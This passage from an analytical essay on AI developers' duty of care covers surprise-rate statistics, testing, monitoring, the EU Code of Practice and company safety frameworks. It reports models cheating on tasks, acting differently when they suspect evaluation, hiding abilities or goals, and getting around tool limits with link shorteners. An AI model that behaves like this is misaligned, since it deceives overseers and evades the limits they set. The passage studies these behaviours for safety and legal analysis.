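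Only those 12 count because each shows behaviour that appears in none of the other 499 sessions. A session picked at random from the 500 has a 12 in 500 chance of being one of them, and the next session should be about as likely to show something new. Because 12 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%.

The rate also falls as testing continues, because the commonest surprises turn up first. Biologists faced the same problem in the 1940s, when Alexander Corbet wanted to know how many new butterfly species he would catch if he spent another two years trapping in Malaya. If the second round of sampling is as long as the first, the expected number of new kinds is

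$$N_1 - N_2 + N_3 - \dots$$

where $N_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. If the developer also saw five behaviours twice and two behaviours three times, it should expect about nine new ones in another 500 sessions.

People can therefore foresee a rate of surprises without foreseeing any one of them. But the estimate depends on how they classify what they see. Suppose the 12 behaviours were all wrong doses, each for a different medicine. The estimate is 2.4% if the testers count them as 12 kinds, but zero if they count them as one kind, "wrong dose", seen 12 times. The formula can't be used to choose between these classifications, and courts have the same trouble with types of harm. It makes sense to group behaviours by the precaution that would address them. A developer deciding whether to install a dose limit can treat all excessive doses as one kind, because the limit would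 stop most of them.

The estimate also doesn't account for how much each surprise matters. An unexpected reply in Spanish adds as much to $N_1$ as one that recommends an overdose. The developer could count only dangerous behaviours, but will often find none in a test of ordinary size.

### When a test finds nothing

If an event hasn't happened in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For example, 3,000 trials without the event put the rate below about 0.1%, at the same confidence. The rule works because the chance that $n$ trials all miss a fault with rate $q$ is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$.

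The last column below applies the rule to the pharmacy chain's 100,000 dosing answers a month.

| Test answers, none dangerous | Upper limit on the rate | Dangerous answers a month at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A lawyer would misuse the rule by telling a jury that, after 3,000 good answers in testing, the developer *expected* 100 dangerous ones a month, as would a developer who said the test had shown there were none.

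### Testing software and driverless cars

Software testers use Good–Turing for *fuzzing*, in which they feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it fails. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating this as a search for species, where a species might be a path through the program's code. If recent inputs hardly ever reach a new path, testers have some reason to stop. But many fuzzers create new inputs by varying ones that worked before, so the inputs aren't independent and the estimate can be wrong. The same problem arises when chatbot testers follow up on something odd.

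The rule of three can be applied to driverless cars. American drivers have had roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a company's cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to do this, and the company would surely have changed the software by then.

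### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model that passes a test may have come close to failing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close, and uses the result to forecast how the model will behave when many more people use it. For each question, it calculates an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behaviour. A question that got a safe answer in the test might still get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts.

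They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of questions grows. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one question in $n$ reaches, the pattern is roughly

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extend the curve. In the made-up example below, a developer has tested 1,000 questions. The exponent falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, from 4 to 3, then 2.25, then about 1.69.

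| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst one | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$) | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 ($10^{-2.25}$) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 ($10^{-1.69}$) | Forecast |

The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 questions about each substance, used a small share of them as the test, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings for the worst question, including some with tests of only 100 questions, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method were too low 72% of the time.

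This accuracy is impressive for such small tests, but a tenfold error matters a great deal in Hand's formula. If a forecast this accurate put the chance of a $10 million poisoning at 1 in 2,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from $500 to $50,000, so the pharmacy developer's $5,000 test might be a waste of money or clearly worth the money.

Jones and colleagues also show that the total risk can be high when no single question is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

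The method requires somebody to name the behaviour first, so it can't forecast one that nobody has thought of. It would suit the pharmacy developer, which could easily have named dangerous doses. The stock-ordering assistant's developer would have had to think of break-ins before it could estimate how often they would happen.

### When the future doesn't resemble the test

All these estimates assume that the test is a random sample of future use. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and later questions from the same source and didn't study what happens when the sources differ. Suppose the pharmacy's testers type complete sentences, while its customers include frightened parents who leave out the child's age. Then 3,000 good answers to the testers are weak evidence that the parents will get good answers. The developer can reduce this problem by testing with real questions from previous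 months, provided customers keep asking similar ones.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million makes a model explain how to build a weapon, ordinary users will rarely come across it. But an attacker who finds it can use it every day and share it with others. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones in Jones and colleagues' study didn't learn from their failures.

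Updates can also make an estimate useless. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment with a task on which models could cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. This change was an improvement, but a developer couldn't have counted on one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

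A developer that wants to know how often updates introduce serious faults should count updates instead of sessions. After 20 updates without a serious fault, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of updates introduce one. By running thousands more sessions on the current version, it would learn a lot about that version but almost nothing about the next.

### Models that suspect a test

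A model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, concerns tests that the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure is for one model in one test, and a model that considers the possibility doesn't necessarily act on it.

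There is some evidence that models act on the belief that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during the company's behavioural tests and judged that, in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct an estimate without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

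Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. When peralice added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. The two sets of results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line also gave the model a strong hint about what the test measured.

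A model that behaves better in tests than in real use is a worry for developers because its test results understate the risk. If a model misbehaves one-fifth as often when it suspects a test, roughly the difference in Fable 5.2's cheating, then 3,000 test sessions without misbehavior put the rate in real use below about 0.5%, not 0.1%. More sessions of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without correcting the bias.

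Counting surprises in real use avoids much of this problem, but only if someone notices them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. A developer with poor monitoring could record fewer surprises each month even as more of them happened.

### A place for what nobody has thought of

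Philosophers have asked how a rational person should decide without being aware of every possibility, a condition that Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call *limited awareness* in *Beyond Uncertainty*. They point out that people can predict that they will become aware of new possibilities but never which ones. They argue that a person can reason about such future discoveries without departing too radically from the standard theory of rational choice, in which people weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

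One of their examples is based on a decision in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist has to choose between releasing a moth that may eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and continuing to uproot the cactus by hand. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and hasn't thought of the possibility that it might eat native plants instead. In reality the moth wiped out the cactus, but other species that Australians introduced to control pests did serious damage.

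The simplest remedy is to add a *catch-all*, a possibility that stands for everything she hasn't thought of.

| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth ignores it | Catch-all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release the moth | Cactus gone | Cactus thrives, money wasted | Unknown |
| Keep uprooting | Cactus thrives | Cactus thrives | Unknown |

Steele and Stefánsson treat this as a first attempt and prefer a different model. Other critics think catch-alls are flawed. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the standard theory, arguing that people who become aware of something new have learned to make finer distinctions. On this view, a developer that learns about overdoses after a change of style has divided up a possibility it already had in mind, such as "the update harms someone".

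The last column is hard to fill in. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought nobody could know what probability to give a catch-all, and proposed measuring potential surprise instead. But a track record can supply a rough probability. If three of 20 similar introductions had caused damage nobody had considered, the conservationist could reasonably start at 15%. A developer with a record of test sessions can get a similar estimate from Good–Turing, at least when future use resembles the tests.

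It is harder to know how bad the unknown outcome would be. The average harm from past surprises is a reasonable first guess, but the next one may be worse than any of them. Even so, the conservationist has a reason to prefer uprooting cactuses, because she can stop at any time, whereas she can't recall the moths once she has released them. Similarly, the more probability a developer assigns to the catch-all, the stronger its reason to try an update in one shop first.

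Anthropic does something similar in words. Its *Risk Report* rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" in its models as very unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. A number would be easier for outsiders to check against later events, if Anthropic explained how it chose that number.

### What a rate can prove about foresight

If a developer had recorded 12 one-off surprises in 500 sessions, the record would be good evidence in court that it foresaw more surprises in general. The rate would help a jury judge whether a general precaution was worth taking, but the jury would also need to know what share of surprises were dangerous.

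The rate would be 2.4% whether the next surprise was an overdose or a reply in Spanish, so it couldn't show that the developer should have found the fault that poisoned the patient.

A test of 3,000 questions that produced no dangerous answers would support the testing excuse. But by the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with as many as 100 dangerous answers a month, and the developer could have calculated this before releasing the update without further checks.

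Courts should be careful about comparing one developer's rate with another's, because a low rate is evidence of safety only if the testers were looking properly. Thorough testers notice more oddities, which raises $N_1$, while a company whose testers write nothing down gets an estimate of zero.

If the developer never calculated a rate, the patient's lawyers might do so from the developer's records. They would use only sessions from before the release, so the accident couldn't change what happened in them. Hindsight could still affect how people sort the sessions, so the sorters shouldn't know how the patient was hurt.

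## What a widened duty would require of developers

A developer that knows roughly how often surprises occur must still decide how to respond. If the duty to identify risks is part of reasonable care, the developer must take every precaution that Hand's formula justifies. It can take precautions at every stage of a model's life, and different kinds of surprise appear at different stages.

### Before and during training

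Before training begins, a developer can forecast when its models will reach a dangerous level of a known ability, such as hacking. A forecast takes little more than a few people's time, and it prepares the developer for an ability that might arrive early. It does not help with abilities that nobody has identified. In the best-known cases, experts have underestimated progress, so a careful developer would start testing well before the forecast date.

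During training, the developer can test saved copies of the model at intervals. This can catch sudden jumps, like the ones Baherwani and colleagues found between consecutive copies. Kendiukhov argues that watching a model develop lets researchers intervene before a dangerous ability has formed, instead of repairing the finished model. So far the evidence comes mostly from small models.

How often a developer should test a model during training depends on what the unfinished model can act on. Suppose an ability appears on an unpredictable day. A developer that tests every ten days will find it about five days late on average, and one that tests daily will find it about half a day late, at ten times the cost. Daily tests are probably worth the money if staff let unfinished copies act on real computers, since OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during internal tests. If nobody uses the model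 until training ends, testing every ten days is enough.

### Finding out what the finished model can do

A finished model may have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and finding them takes strong elicitation. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often brought the abilities back without the password. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose a hidden ability when testers know which one they are looking for.

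The number of attempts a test allows also affects its result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies, mentions results that count as a success if any of five attempts works. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass such a test 67% of the time. Attackers can also try five times, so the higher figure is usually more realistic.

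Strong elicitation takes skilled staff and time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 business days for most tests of dangerous abilities.

Open-ended testing, in which people explore a model without a checklist, is the main way to find unanticipated behaviour before release. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model and couldn't see its training data or internal workings. All the teams knew there was something to find, which a developer normally doesn't know.

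Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes surprises the company found in its own tests and daily work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A safety engineer would be unlikely to list that trick in advance, but someone who reads what the model did can notice it. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

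Open-ended testing could go on forever, but as with fuzzing, testers have some reason to stop when new sessions rarely show anything new. The method works less well if the model suspects it is being tested. cheema notes that the share of Anthropic's test transcripts affected by such suspicion rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2. Reading records of ordinary use, as Anthropic did, partly avoids this problem.

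### After every change

The evidence for re-testing after fine-tuning is especially strong, because researchers have found many faults by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can damage behaviour that previously worked, as happened with the pharmacy assistant, and re-testing catches this damage.

At $5,000 a test, the pharmacy developer would pay $60,000 a year to test monthly updates to the assistant and $260,000 to test weekly ones. A developer that found this too expensive could run a short automatic test after each update, and the full test only when the short one showed a change. The short test would have to include written answers about doses, because Shi, Kou and Zhou found that a multiple-choice test can miss the damage.

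Developers need to retest a model when they give it a new tool, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose an AI assistant orders medicine for a pharmacy and mistakes 10 boxes for 1,000. The mistake does little harm if the assistant can only draft the order for a person to sign. If the developer lets it place the order, the same mistake could leave other pharmacies without the medicine.

### Allowing for later gains

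A model can become more dangerous after release even if its developer changes nothing, because users find better prompts and build better tools. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some test, users have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 12 points after release, and the test is accurate to within 5 points. The developer should then add safeguards once a model scores 43. The drawback is that this will restrict some models that would never have reached 60.

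A safety margin only helps if people can tell when a model has entered it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reassuringly, they disagreed while both still thought the danger was low. Still, if a developer and a well-informed reviewer can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer should probably act as if it has.

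### Release, monitoring and stopping

A developer can release a model to a few users first. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 100 shops, each giving 1,000 dosing answers a month, and tries the update in one shop for a month while a pharmacist reads every answer. The pharmacist will see about ten dangerous answers if one in 100 is dangerous, but has a 90% chance of seeing none if the rate is one in 10,000. A trial in one shop is therefore good at finding common faults, and mainly limits the harm from rare ones. It takes the pharmacist's time, and the other 99 shops wait a month for shorter answers.

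Developers can also restrict access by type of customer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. This limits who can exploit a surprising ability, though it does little to help developers discover one.

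Faults too rare for any test to catch will appear only in use, so monitoring has to continue after release. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. The highest-rated measure was reporting incidents and sharing security information, which between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed would be effective. Assessing risks before release and having outsiders audit the model also rated well. At least 91% thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. These are opinions, and nobody has yet measured how many AI accidents incident reporting prevents.

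A developer has to monitor its safeguards as well as its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic would probably have found the gap within a day if it had run an automatic daily test that used the contractors' connection to send a question the filters should block.

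Finally, a developer needs a rule for stopping, written before anyone has a reason to bend it. The rule would specify which test results or incidents require the developer to pause training, withdraw an update or restore the old version. It makes sure that somebody acts on what the other precautions reveal, though it doesn't detect surprises itself. The main drawback is an occasional pause for a false alarm.

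Some companies avoid fixed rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that xAI's framework doesn't explicitly define how the company decides whether to release a model, and that xAI argues a model's benefits may outweigh the risks a test has identified. Hand's formula allows that argument in principle, but without a fixed rule, the company will weigh the benefits against the risks when it most wants to release the model.

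A rule is also of little use if the company won't follow it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't honour. That is true, but it is also a good reason to have someone outside the company enforce the rule.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code covers most of these precautions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's central process as a cycle in which the company identifies risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards until they are.

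The Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission can enforce against them from 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, those with the most advanced models, and the pharmacy developer almost certainly isn't one of them.

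Companies that sign must identify *systemic* risks, which roughly means large-scale harms that come from the most advanced abilities. They do this by "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model", using information about similar models, incidents and near misses. Four risks are always on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control over a model
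- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies must also test their models, including with open-ended tests run "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is close to a written duty to look for surprises, but the open-ended tests belong to the stage where a company analyses risks it has already identified. A company could therefore explore a model's hacking ability thoroughly and never look for other kinds of danger. If it found one by chance, it would have to consider it the next time it drew up its list of risks. METR's sample policy for developers is better on this point because it has a separate section on exploratory testing and how to use the findings.

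The Code is stricter about changes. If further training, a new tool or more computing power materially changes what a model can do or tends to do, the company must reassess the model. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the new version. But a company that expects an update to affect only the length of the model's answers may see nothing material to reassess.

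The Code normally requires outside testing, but this requirement has a similar gap. A company can skip the testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on short tests of ability, and the company must know of no difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. Emergent misalignment can leave ability scores unchanged, so a misaligned model could meet both conditions if the company hasn't looked for the misalignment.

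The Code requires companies to set safety margins that allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The last requirement is particularly sensible, because a company that has underestimated three models in a row should expect to underestimate the fourth.

Under the Code, a company must send a first report of a serious incident within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The Code also states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to report.

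Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one, and the court found a breach of the duty of care. A developer that ignored the Code therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors had ignored it too.

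### How three companies' frameworks compare

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The early versions of three of these policies scheduled re-testing by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold and Google DeepMind after every sixfold. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI would have tested six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

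Later versions rely more on judgment and change quickly. Anthropic put three into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 policy and reports with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to test again | With each new model, plus a risk report every three to six months | When a change makes the earlier assessment out of date, or an update turns out unexpectedly capable | Regularly, and more often if progress is fast |
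| Margin | Early-warning thresholds for some dangers | Tests try to match what a skilled attacker could get from the model | Alert levels that a model should reach before the dangerous level |
| Dangers on no list | Estimates the risk of unknown misalignment, and argues that its list of threats is sufficient | Studies some extra categories that have no fixed thresholds yet | Adds categories as research identifies them, such as harmful manipulation in 2025 |

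Google DeepMind's approach to margins is the clearest, because it ties the alert level to the time until the next test. OpenAI's rule for updates is partly circular, since the company has to test an update to learn that it is unexpectedly capable. The rule also wouldn't cover an update like the pharmacy developer's, which made the model worse.

None of the three deals well with dangers that are not already listed. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but the 2025 version concentrates on named ones. Anthropic at least states openly that its analysis of threats is sufficient, as a claim for others to check. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of such reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers.

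Independent ratings also show that this is a weak point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares each company's methods with the Code's requirements, including the one on unexpected behaviours. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for the Code's safety measures as a whole. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and different colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost all the companies failed to search systematically for unknown risks.

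Those scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company may do less than its framework requires, or more, as Anthropic arguably did when it published its review of unintended actions. A written promise is still useful to a court because it shows that the company considered the precaution practical.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Even a company that runs every test may get no warning of a large jump in ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses how Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help people with dangerous biology. Teams of experts used the model to write research reports. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which details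 mattered.

Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about such tests, agrees that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biology. But he expects a later model to make a sudden leap, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its decision.

His doubt is reasonable if one weak skill is holding the model back. Suppose a project succeeds only if the literature review, the calculations and the scientific judgment are all good, and the model's chances of doing these well are 95%, 90% and 10%. The project then succeeds about 9% of the time. If the next model's chance on judgment improves to 80%, the success rate rises to 68%, even though the other two skills haven't changed. Testers could get some warning by measuring judgment separately, but they would have to know that it was the skill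 holding the model back.

If developers can't rely on tests for early warning, they can at least delay the uses of a new model that would be hardest to reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced an experiment with such a delay at the company. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, testers could find a fault before the model has helped to build its successor. Anthropic gives up two weeks of the model's help with that research, and the experiment is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

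The main criticism is that a 14-day wait is too short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that self-improving AI might need six more model generations to reach an extreme level of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

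The fourteen-day wait is also too short by the EU Code's standard for testing. It includes ten business days, half the number that is appropriate for most tests under the Code. A better rule would keep the model out of capabilities research until the tests are finished.

### What each position would make compulsory

Supporters of the three positions would treat these precautions differently. The table uses the first-report version of the excuse, and its last column assumes strict liability with compulsory insurance, roughly as Weil proposes. A precaution is compulsory if leaving it out could make the developer liable, or if the law requires it directly. Under strict liability most precautions are optional, because the developer pays for the harm whether or not it took them.

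| Precaution | Emergence excuses | Emergence widens the duty | Fault is the wrong test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts and tests during training | Optional | Compulsory for the most capable models | Optional |
| Strong elicitation | Compulsory for abilities already reported in similar models | Compulsory if a hidden ability could do serious harm | Optional |
| Open-ended testing | Optional, and finding a fault ends the excuse | Compulsory for as long as it is worth its cost | Optional |
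| New tests after fine-tuning or a new tool | Compulsory for faults already reported | Compulsory | Optional |
| Safety margin | Optional | Compulsory if later gains are likely | Optional |
| Staged release and monitoring | Compulsory once a similar fault is known | Compulsory | Optional |
| Stopping after a clear warning | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| Records showing that the developer took care | Irrelevant until the first report | Compulsory in practice, since the case may depend on them | Irrelevant to compensation |
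| Insurance | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
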